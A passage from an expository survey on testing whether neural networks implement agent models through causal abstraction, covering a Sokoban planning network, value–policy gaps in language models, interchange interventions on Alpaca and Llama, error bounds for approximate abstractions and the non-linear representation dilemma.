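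Suppose we apply to this network a theorem about agents that maximise their reward, taking the reward to be the one used in training. The theorem predicts the short route. If we ignore walking and assume that the last push finishes the level, the short route earns 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 and the long one 11 − 1.3 = 9.7. Training also discounted later rewards by 3 per cent per step, which widens the gap to about 8.5 against 6.5. The network took the long route, so the bridging premise is false in that situation.

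In ordinary levels the premise may be close enough to the truth, since the shorter path usually connects first. A theorem that requires only low regret on such levels could therefore still apply, but not one about how an agent responds when its reward changes. If each step added 0.1 to the reward instead of subtracting it, a reward maximiser that knew this would delay finishing the level. The network with frozen weights would behave as before, because it doesn't receive the reward as an input and its path channels contain no step penalty to change.

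The training process does respond to the step penalty, as it did to the cheese in the mouse example. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an extra "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the resulting networks waited instead of pacing.

We could also drop the step cost from the assumed utility and count only the boxes delivered. This fits the path channels better, but both routes then have the same utility, so the theorem no longer predicts which one the network will take.

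### The high-level model these findings suggest

The findings suggest a causal model with four main variables, which the network updates at every step:

- the *board*, meaning the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and agent;
- the *plan*, which gives each square a direction for a future push or move, or none, and which the network computes from the board and its previous plan;
- the *value* of each candidate path, which targets raise and obstacles lower;
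- the *action*, which is the direction that the plan gives for the agent's square.

The evidence for them is uneven. The table also includes two quantities that a full account of the network would need.

| Variable | Place in the network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Input; eight channels that mostly mark targets | Input can be set freely; internal copy only read out |
| Plan: box moves | 20 channels | Tested by intervention, 86.3% success |
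| Plan: agent moves | 10 channels | Tested by intervention, 53.2% success |
| Value of a path | Strength of path channels | Partly tested: pruning, and a few constructed levels |
| Action | Eight next-move channels | Tested by intervention, about 99% success |
| Which box to move next | Unknown | Readable with a probe (F1 of 74.2), but edits worked only 5.5% of the time |
| Predicted future reward | Final block | Not tested |

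The value is the weakest part of the model. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning, and say that they have located its value function. By the standard in the forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, we should be able to separate such a system into a goal and a process that optimises for it. In this network, the same numbers store a path and determine how strongly it competes, so raising a path's value also makes it more firmly part of the plan. Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of low-level variables for the plan and the value, so one would have to find an alignment map that separates the plan and the value or merge them into a single variable.

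An interchange intervention would be a better test of the plan. One could run the network on two levels with the same walls and boxes but different targets, copy the path channels from one run to the other, and check whether the next several moves follow the copied plan. The high-level model predicts moves beyond the first, because the plan persists, but it also predicts that the network will revise the plan once it conflicts with the targets on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar behavior in 2024, when the network usually found a better plan after they stopped enforcing a poor one.

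### Language models that rank actions well and choose badly

In the Sokoban network, researchers can both read the plan and use it to change the network's behaviour. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in three language models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers could decode which available action was best, but the models often chose another.

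In Grid, the first of two tasks, a model has 24 steps to cross a 5-by-5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt lists everything it has seen. The 7B model reached the goal on 12.6 per cent of the maps, and 81.2 per cent of its attempts contained a loop in which it alternated between two actions. The two larger models succeeded on 55 to 58 per cent of the maps. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model has 15 steps to buy a product that matches an instruction, and it earns a reward between 0 and 1.

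In Grid, Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps that would remain to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. They trained a linear readout to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards. The readout compared the activations for two products and predicted which was worth more. These activations also came from before the model started to reply.

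| Task and model | Both right | Only readout right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

The opposite mismatch, a right choice with a wrong readout, occurred in at most 1.8 per cent of Grid states and 12.7 per cent of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call the gap *value–policy dissociation*.

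If the decoded value is the "value" in an agent model that always chooses the action with the highest value, the readout and the choice should always agree. For the 7B model in Grid, they agree in at most 39.9 per cent of states, even if every case where both were wrong counts as agreement. In WebShop, no model gets above 51 per cent, and choosing randomly between two products would give 50. This agent model therefore fails before any intervention, even though the readout is right in about 98 per cent of Grid states.

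The models might still be maximising something else. The readout recovers the value that the researchers trained it to find, and the model may not act on that value. The gap sizes also describe only these three models, which date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Changing the value and changing the choice

Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices by moving the activations along the readout's direction. Edits just large enough to produce the desired decoded value had little effect at any layer. Larger edits changed the choices at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

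Their second method, *Natural Value Transport*, learns how activations change when values change. For Grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. They then fitted a linear map from the differences in decoded values to the differences in activations. For WebShop, they compared pairs of products on the same page. Edits based on these maps shifted choices more consistently, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not, nor did edits from a scrambled version of the map.

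Results improved in every case when the readout picked the action and the new edit pushed the model towards it. On 100 test maps in Grid, successes rose from 14 to 30 for the 7B model, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 for the 32B model. Average rewards in WebShop rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

This is useful for control, but it doesn't show that the edit acts on a value. Marking a cell as blocked changes what the model represents about the map as well as the values of its moves, and Luo and colleagues say they don't assume otherwise. The edit may therefore work by changing the model's belief about obstacles. In Grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move, which may explain part of the improvement there. Above all, an edit could make a model choose better actions even if the unedited model wasn't using its values.

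### What it takes to show that a network uses a variable

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, state the difference between containing a variable and using it formally. Split a network into a first part that turns the input into activations *z*, and a second part *f*₂ that turns *z* into the output. Let *g* be a readout, and let *h* pick out the aspect of the output that interests us, such as the chosen move. The network contains the variable if *g*(*z*) matches the corresponding fact about the world. For the variable to be causal, there must also be a function φ such that

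$$h(f_2(z))=\varphi(g(z)).$$

In Grid, where *g* gives the four values and φ picks the highest, the equation fails in at least a third of states. Li and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. If *z* has two parts, the readout may use only the first while *f*₂ uses only the second. The readout can then be perfect even though the variable has no effect on the output. If the two parts always agree on natural inputs, the equation will also appear to hold, so Li and colleagues recommend testing it on activations that no natural input produces.

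They also ask whether an equally simple readout could recover the variable directly from the input. If it could, finding the variable in the activations would not show that the network had computed it. Luo and colleagues compared their Grid readout with Manhattan distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical steps to the goal and ignores obstacles. The Grid readout did better when the model had to go around an obstacle. That rules out one shortcut, but a readout trained on the map in the prompt would have been a closer comparison. A powerful readout can also add structure that the activations lack. For this reason, the decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicts all the steps of a plan at once instead of predicting each step from the previous ones.

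Tests on rhyming couplets found a variable that three language models contain but only one uses. After a first line that ends in "fright", a language model might end the second with "night". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on the activations at the line break. The probes could predict the coming rhyme in the largest models Ma and Rui tested from three families, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme. In the Gemma model, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the new rhyme, although the rate varied between 40 and 90 per cent across the five pairs of prompts. In the other two models almost none did. Swapping the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they took the rhyme from there. Information about the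 rhyme may reach the line break in these models without being used in any later computation.

An agent model may also include predictions of what each action will do, and decoding the current state doesn't test those. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied networks that learn to predict a simulated running robot's future. In three of them, a readout could recover the robot's speed and the real effects of different actions on it. But the networks' own predictions of those effects, five steps ahead, were worse than predicting no effect. Accurate reward prediction doesn't rule out such errors either. In another family of five networks, the one that predicted the effects of actions worst was among the best at predicting reward, and it performed very poorly at planning.

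A model's actions can also conflict with its beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, but moved that way anyway. Okcu and colleagues also fitted a value function to the model's choices. In new situations, the function predicted 29.2 per cent of choices when the model answered immediately and 45.2 per cent when it reasoned first, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four moves. Such low accuracy is weak support for an agent model, and it makes any estimate of how far the language model departs from its own values uncertain.

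The activation edits they tried during the reasoning gave them only limited control over the model's action, but when they transplanted written reasoning from a different decision, the action followed the transplanted text. This suggests that when a model reasons in writing before it acts, the low-level variables in a test of an agent model should include the text as well as the activations.

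## A language model comparing prices: approximate abstraction in a large network

Most of the experiments on acting networks set activations to values the researchers had chosen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an older experiment that used interchange interventions to compare four complete algorithms inside a language model. The model was Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and follows written instructions. Each prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, and then gave the item's price. If the range is $2.50 to $7.50, the right answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50.

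Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the prompts correctly. The researchers had limited the prompts to brackets between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower or wider ones. They had also tried mathematics, logic and programming tasks on several other models, but mostly struggled to find any that the models did well. The price task is trivial for 2026 models, so the experiment is now of interest for its method.

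### Four algorithms with the same answers

The researchers proposed four high-level models:

- *Left boundary*: one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, and the output step checks the upper bound.
- *Left and right boundary*: two variables record whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The answer is "yes" if both are true.
- *Midpoint distance*: one variable holds the midpoint of the bracket. The answer is "yes" if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the bracket's width.
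- *Bracket identity*: one variable holds the whole bracket, and the output step checks whether the price lies inside it.

All four algorithms give the right answer on every prompt, so Alpaca's ordinary answers can't show which one it uses, but swapping values between runs can. Suppose the base prompt has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source prompt has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The right answer to both is "no". Copying the source's value for "above the lower bound" makes it true in the base run. Since 1.50 is below 7.50, both boundary algorithms now predict "yes". Copying the midpoint instead moves it from 5.00 to 6.00, which is 4.50 away from the price, so the midpoint algorithm still predicts "no". The bracket algorithm also predicts "no" when the bracket is copied, because 1.50 lies outside the source's bracket.

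### Learning how much to swap

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, each of Alpaca's 32 layers produces 4,096 activations. With ordinary distributed alignment search, a thorough researcher would have to try swapping every number of rotated coordinates from 1 to 4,096. Boundless DAS learns the number together with the rotation. It gives each high-level variable a block of coordinates between a lower boundary *a* and an upper boundary *b*, and swaps coordinate *k* by the fraction

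$$m_k=\sigma\!\left(\frac{k-a}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-k}{\beta}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The parameter β, called the temperature, controls how sharp the block's boundaries are. Training starts with β at 50. For a block from 0 to 300, coordinate 290 then has a fraction of about 0.55 and coordinate 310 a fraction of about 0.45. Moving the boundary slightly changes these fractions slightly, so gradient descent can make the block larger or smaller, whichever works better. During training β falls to 0.1, and the two fractions become 1 and 0. For the final test, the researchers round every fraction to 0 or 1, which makes the swap an ordinary one.

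In successful searches, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400. In unsuccessful searches, the block of coordinates shrank to nothing.

The researchers searched seven of the layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Each search used 20,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor. All the experiments together took about two weeks on 16 A100s.

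### Scores for right and wrong candidates

The table gives each algorithm's highest IIA over all the places searched. It also gives the approximate IIA with a random rotation, because a yes-or-no answer is often right by luck.

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

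The two boundary algorithms beat their baselines by 36 to 40 points, while the other two algorithms beat theirs by 10 to 12. The boundary algorithms are compatible because the left-boundary model is the two-boundary model with one comparison moved into the output step. Their best scores came from around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and then from later layers at the last token of the prompt. The researchers conclude that Alpaca makes the comparisons just after the price and copies the results to the last token.

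To test whether the alignments held beyond the prompts used to find them, the researchers changed the prompts while keeping the rotation fixed. A rotation learned on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. The two-boundary model's score fell from 0.86 to 0.83 when the prompts opened with irrelevant sentences, such as one about pigeons at the cinema, and by the same amount when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In a network of the same design with random weights, the search found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, but their scores fell to 0 on the changed prompts.

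### What a score below 100 per cent leaves open

An IIA of 0.86 means that 14 swaps in 100 gave the wrong answer. Some failures are expected because the high-level model always solves the task and Alpaca doesn't. But the IIA was only 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, so Alpaca's ordinary mistakes explain little of the shortfall.

The other failures could have several causes. The search may have missed the best rotation. Alpaca may store part of the comparison at another token, or in a form that no rotation can isolate. Or it may use a different method for some prices. The score would be the same in each case, but only a different method would make the high-level model wrong about how Alpaca works.

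On prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly, the IIA was 0.71. The researchers suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. Having only two possible answers weakens this evidence, because a swap can count as a success without affecting Alpaca. Suppose the right answer is "yes", Alpaca says "no", and the high-level model predicts "no" after a swap. If the swap has no effect, Alpaca still says "no", which matches the prediction.

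Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation with an IIA of 70 per cent is mostly right or could still be completely misleading. IIA alone can't answer this because it doesn't show which swaps fail or how much the failures matter.

### Worst cases and averages

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define the error of an abstraction more strictly. They measure the distance *d* between the translated result of a low-level intervention and the high-level model's prediction. The error is the largest distance that any permitted intervention *i* produces on any input *u*:

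$$\max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(L_i(u)),\,H_{\omega(i)}(u)\big).$$

The full definition also translates the inputs, in whichever way makes the error smallest. If the error is at most α, every prediction of the high-level model is within α of the truth. If the error is 0, the abstraction is exact.

Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance because people who study the same system may care about different variables. In an agent model, one could ignore errors about the agent's walking speed and heavily weight errors about whether its off switch works.

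When the inputs have probabilities, they average the distance over inputs instead of taking the largest, but still use the worst intervention. In an invented example, we set "above the lower bound" to true on 100 prompts, and the network disagrees with the high-level model on 2 of them. When we set it to false on the same prompts, the network disagrees on 18. Each disagreement counts as a distance of 1.

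| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst intervention and worst prompt | 1 |
| Worst intervention, average over prompts | 0.18 |
| Average over interventions and prompts | 0.10 |

IIA corresponds to the last row, so here it would be 0.90. If 90% of the tested swaps set the variable to true, IIA would rise to 0.964 without any change in the network.

Models with the same average error can also make errors of very different sizes. A model that is always wrong by 1 dollar has the same average error as a model that is wrong by 100 dollars once in 100 cases. So Beckers and colleagues offer another measure, the probability that the error exceeds a chosen limit.

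They also consider high-level interventions that one can carry out in many ways. For example, one could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is unlikely to do this. They therefore average over the ways of carrying out an intervention, weighting each by how likely it is. Similarly, many activation patterns in a network could mean "above the lower bound", but interchange interventions use only the patterns that real prompts produce.

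In practice, researchers estimate IIA from a sample of swaps. If one swap in 333 fails, a test of 1,000 random swaps will find no failures about 5 per cent of the time. A perfect score on 1,000 swaps is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such swaps fail, but only an exhaustive check or a proof can put a limit on the worst case.

### When an approximate match is enough for a theorem

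How much error is acceptable in a bridging premise depends on the theorem's conclusion. The results below are short derivations, not findings about any particular network.

Suppose an agent model predicts a probability distribution *P* over outcomes, while the network actually produces a distribution *Q*. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, we can turn *P* into *Q* by moving at most ε of the probability from some outcomes to others. The most this can change the expected utility is by moving all of it from the best outcome to the worst, or the reverse. Therefore

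$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[U]-\mathbb{E}_Q[U]\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min}).$$

In the umbrella example, the utility is 0 for staying dry without the umbrella, −1 for carrying it and −5 for getting wet, so the range is 5. If ε is 0.02, the expected utility can be wrong by at most 0.1. If the utility of getting wet were −5,000 instead of −5, the same ε would allow an error of up to 100. So the bound is weak when some unlikely outcome is very bad, and there is no bound if utility has no limits.

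An IIA can provide a value for ε. If the network and the high-level model give different outputs in at most 1 per cent of cases, the probability of any event that depends only on the output differs by at most 0.01. So if the tested swaps are a fair sample of the situations that the theorem covers, an IIA of 0.99 gives an ε of 0.01, and Alpaca's IIA of 0.86 gives an ε of 0.14.

Errors accumulate when an agent acts repeatedly. If the network agrees with the model with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it agrees at all of 100 steps is

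$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

To raise this to 0.99, the network would have to agree with probability 0.9999 at each step. At 0.86 per step, it would agree at all of ten steps only 22 per cent of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the true rate of agreement over a whole run could be higher or lower. If all the failures occur in the same 1 per cent of runs, the network agrees throughout the other 99 per cent. If every run contains exactly one failure, equally likely to occur at any of the 100 steps, the network never agrees throughout a run. A first disagreement may also lead the network into untested situations, where its error rate could be much higher.

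Conclusions about the best action are even more fragile. The umbrella agent compares 5*b*, its expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home, with its loss from carrying it, which is 1. The two are equal when its belief *b* is 0.2. The agent carries the umbrella at 0.2001 and leaves it at 0.1999, so an error of 0.0002 in the belief can reverse the decision. Any error, however small, can reverse it if the belief is close enough to 0.2.

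The reversal does very little harm, however. If the right belief is 0.2001, leaving the umbrella has an expected cost of 1.0005, only 0.0005 more than carrying it. In general, if the network's estimate of each option's expected utility is wrong by at most η, the option it ranks highest is at most 2η worse than the best one. The network is certain to rank the best option highest if that option's expected utility exceeds every other's by more than 2η. With an error of at most 0.1 per option, a gap of more than 0.2 is enough. Both umbrella decisions meet this condition, since the options differ by 0.5 when the forecast is "cloudy" and by 2.5 when it is "storm".

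A theorem that concludes regret is low can therefore still apply despite a small error, but a theorem about which action the agent takes also requires a clear gap between the options. A small average error isn't enough to conclude that something never happens, as the off-switch example showed.

One also has to measure the error in high-level terms, because translating the network's states into those terms can magnify small differences. Beckers and colleagues prove that if a high-level model is exact for an idealised system, and the real system's states differ from the idealised ones by at most α, then the high-level model's error is at most *k*α, where *k* is the most that the translation magnifies such a difference. *k* can be large. In the handmade equality network, an output of 0 means "yes" and 0.01 means "no", so if we count the difference between the two answers as 1, *k* is at least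 100.

### Different models for different inputs

One can also limit each high-level model to the inputs on which it works, instead of accepting errors. Pîslar and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Each candidate model had one intermediate variable, which held one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

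In the first four layers, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the sum of the first two numbers had a higher IIA than the other two partial sums, probably because the network processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. No partial sum fitted perfectly, though. The model that stores only the total had a perfect score in every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the total.

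Their method divides the inputs among the candidates as follows:

1. Test every pair of inputs under each candidate, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source.
2. For each candidate, rank the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed. Starting from the top, add inputs to a set for as long as the IIA within the set stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest set to its candidate, remove those inputs and repeat the process with the rest.
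4. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The *strength* of the explanation is the share of inputs that a non-trivial model covers. Raising the threshold usually lowers the strength, so accuracy trades off against coverage.

Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". The task can be solved by working out the part in brackets and then applying the outer "not", or by first moving the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns the example into "X or not Y". They built candidates from both methods and tested them in layer 10. With a threshold of 100 per cent, single candidates covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of two covered 75 per cent, and another covered 88 per cent, or 56 of the 64.

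With a threshold of 80 per cent, each candidate covered all the inputs by itself. Anyone who accepted an IIA of 0.8 as good enough would therefore have accepted every candidate, including variables from two different ways of solving the problem.

The combined models are more accurate, but their perfect scores count only swaps between inputs in the same set. The method also chooses the sets by looking at which swaps succeed, so it produces a list of inputs rather than a rule. A list is enough when there are only 64 inputs and it includes all of them. But a theorem about agents usually has to apply to new situations. That would require a rule that determines in advance which high-level model applies, and the rule would have to be tested on fresh inputs.

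### Cheaper searches and a study of Llama

Searching a large network takes a lot of computation, mainly because the researcher doesn't know where to look. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) narrow the search by comparing the effects of swaps before learning any rotation. They record how swapping each high-level variable changes the right answers, and how swapping the activations at each place in the network changes its outputs. They then match variables to places with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Distributed alignment search then has to run only at the best matches.

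The test used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. The prompts were multiple-choice questions such as "A banana is yellow. What color is a banana?", with four lettered answers. The high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. A full search for these two variables, across 26 layers and ten subspace sizes, required 520 rotations. It took 510 minutes and reached an average IIA of 0.896. The guided search learned 20 rotations in its final stage, took 25 minutes in all and reached 0.875. Almost all of the drop was in the position variable, whose score fell from 0.922 to 0.881.

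On smaller networks, the faster methods were almost as accurate. For a network that adds four-bit binary numbers, both searches reached 0.991, one in 55 seconds and the other in 15. On the same-or-different task, matching individual neurons without rotation took 4 seconds instead of 184 and scored 0.993 instead of 0.997. Chang and colleagues report separate scores for swaps that should change a variable and swaps that shouldn't, because a method that finds nothing can score perfectly on the second kind. They also caution that a high IIA doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

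Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama might have reached the answer by moving six places around it. Alternatively, it could have added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 into February.

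To test this, they copied activations from layer 18 of a run on a question about months into a run on an ordinary addition problem. If Llama had already reached February by moving around the circle, these activations would not distinguish 14 from 2. In over 60 per cent of cases, Llama gave the sum that the addition model predicts, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. When they copied activations in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama often answered "February".

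Within each task, they used distributed alignment search to find the two inputs and the answer in subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096. The next table compares these results with those for Alpaca and Gemma.

| Network | Task | IIA | Prompts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion | Price within a bracket | 0.86 to 0.90 | All |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Multiple choice | 0.88 to 0.90 | Only those answered correctly |
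| Llama, 8 billion | Months, weekdays, hours | 0.85 to 0.99 | Only those answered correctly |
| Llama, 8 billion | Adding two numbers | 0.62 to 0.97 | Only those answered correctly |

The low scores for addition are for the two numbers being added, and the high score is for their sum. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama has already begun to combine the numbers by the point where they looked for them.

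Llama answers only 65 per cent of the 288 questions about months correctly (last column of the table). A high-level model that always names the right month therefore disagrees with Llama on 35 per cent of them, even before any swap. The high scores support a claim about the questions that Llama gets right, but they are not enough for a theorem that has to hold for all the questions.

A better high-level model could include the network's mistakes. *Interpretability at Scale* points out that IIA can reach 100 per cent even for an inaccurate network if the high-level model makes the same errors. The Llama results suggest putting the errors in the step that converts a sum into a month. For questions about months that Llama answered incorrectly, copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the right sum in 63 per cent of cases, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed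 at the conversion.

### People still supply the candidates

A person has to write down the high-level model's variables and rules before any of these methods can be used. Boundless DAS then finds the size of a subspace, and PLOT finds a promising layer. A good score shows that a candidate model does better than the other candidates people thought of.

Another candidate algorithm for the price task counts how many of the two bounds lie below the price. The count is 0 if the item is too cheap, 1 if it is inside the bracket and 2 if it is too expensive, so the answer is "yes" only when the count is 1. None of the four algorithms works like this. In the earlier example, the base price of 1.50 gives a count of 0 and the source price of 9.50 gives a count of 2. If the source count replaces the base count, the counting model predicts "no", while the boundary algorithms predict "yes". An experiment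 could compare the two predictions, but only after someone had proposed the counting model.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. The variable may be absent, the network may store it in a way that a rotation can't isolate, or the search may have stopped too early. Researchers have to decide whether to reject the candidate or adjust it. Feucht and colleagues first numbered the weekdays starting with Monday as 1, but when they copied activations from weekday questions into addition problems, the answers were four too high. They therefore counted Monday as 5 in these experiments. They are confident that Llama uses addition for weekdays, but say they don't understand how it numbers them. The adjustment is reasonable for exploratory work, but a test of a bridging premise would have to set the numbering in advance and use new data.

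The tasks also remain narrow. A simple formula determines the single short answer to each prompt, and the study of Llama doesn't cover even slight variations such as "four months before July". Between 2023 and 2026 the searches came to require much less computation, but the language models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and no task requires a model to weigh the consequences of different actions.

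## Untrained networks that pass the test: why unrestricted mappings prove nothing

The searches in Alpaca, Gemma and Llama looked for variables by rotating activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, however convoluted. More complex maps might find variables that a network stores in a form no rotation can isolate. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing every invertible map makes the test worthless. Under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention on the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The network therefore counts as implementing every algorithm that solves the task.

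The assumptions are:

1. *Countable inputs.* One could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. *No information lost between layers.* Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly have this property when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.
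3. *Every output reachable from every layer.* For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie. In theory a language model can have words that it can never produce, but this seems to be rare.
4. *Enough room.* Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron to itself, in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
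5. *The task solved.* The network gives the right answer on every input.

Large networks plausibly meet the first four, or come close. Only the fifth depends on what the network has learned.

### Finding a belief in a network that has none

An invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose the umbrella agent also considers its clothes. The penalty for getting wet is 5 in a suit and 1 in a raincoat, and the penalty for carrying the umbrella is 1. The agent carries the umbrella only if its belief in rain, multiplied by the penalty for getting wet, is more than 1.

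A network could instead just number the four possible situations. The first of its three middle neurons holds the number, and the other two stay at 0. The network outputs "carry the umbrella" if the number is above 3.5.

| Situation | First neuron | Belief × cost in the agent model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, raincoat | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Leave |
| Cloudy, suit | 2 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | Leave |
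| Storm, raincoat | 3 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Leave |
| Storm, suit | 4 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | Carry |

The network makes the same decisions as the agent, but it doesn't store a belief and a cost separately. With a free choice of map, we can find both anyway:

1. Let the map send the activations for situation *k* to the point (*k*, *k*, *k*). Assign the first coordinate to the belief and the second to the cost, and keep the third as a spare. Each coordinate now identifies the situation by itself, so we can look up the belief from the first (0.1 for situations 1 and 2, 0.7 for 3 and 4) and the cost from the second.
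2. Copy the belief from "storm, raincoat" into "cloudy, suit". The result is the point (3, 2, 2). No situation produces this point, so we are still free to choose which activations it stands for.
3. The agent model now has a belief of 0.7 and a cost of 5, so it predicts "carry". We therefore let (3, 2, 2) stand for activations that make the network carry the umbrella, for example with the first neuron at 5.
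4. Do the same for the other 59 points that mix different situations, and give each its own activations. We can't run out, because infinitely many numbers lie above 3.5 and infinitely many below it.

Every swap now succeeds, so the IIA is 1. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. If the inputs are countable, so are the mixed points. The activations that lead to a given answer are uncountable, because if an activation gives that answer without a tie, small changes to it don't alter the answer. The map can therefore always send a mixed point to an unused activation that gives the right answer. Sutter and colleagues also show how to extend the map to all other activations while keeping it invertible.

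The same network also fits a model with no beliefs or costs. One variable in this model records whether there is a storm, and another records whether the situation is number 1 or number 4. The model outputs "carry" if both are true. If we copy the second variable from situation 1 into situation 3, this model predicts "carry". In the agent model, copying the cost between the same situations gives 0.7 × 1, and the prediction is "leave". Both models can have an IIA of 1 because each comes with its own map, and the two maps assign different activations to the point (3, 1, 3).

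If any map between the network and the agent model is allowed, saying that a network implements a utility maximiser means only that it is large enough and behaves as the maximiser would on the given inputs. We could check that behaviour without looking inside the network. The claim therefore can't support a theorem that depends on internal structure, such as the corrigibility bound, which assumes that someone can locate the agent's learned utility.

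### High scores without training

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a search can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps and compared them with rotations. Their nonlinear maps were reversible residual networks, neural networks in which every step can be undone exactly. Adding layers makes the map more powerful.

The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the same-or-different task. With rotations, the IIA of the two-comparison procedure dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the two comparisons could be found. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer helped locate them. The next experiment used an untrained network with random weights. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on swaps that the search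 had not used.

The search failed for a third algorithm, which stores the first object itself instead of a comparison. Accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, although it should be possible to align this algorithm too. The map couldn't fit its training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but it fitted over 99 per cent when there were 1,000, evidently by memorising them. The map in the proof amounts to an enormous lookup table, and a search can only find a map simple enough to learn.

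The second set of experiments used four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but Sutter and colleagues found perfect alignments in untrained versions of all four.

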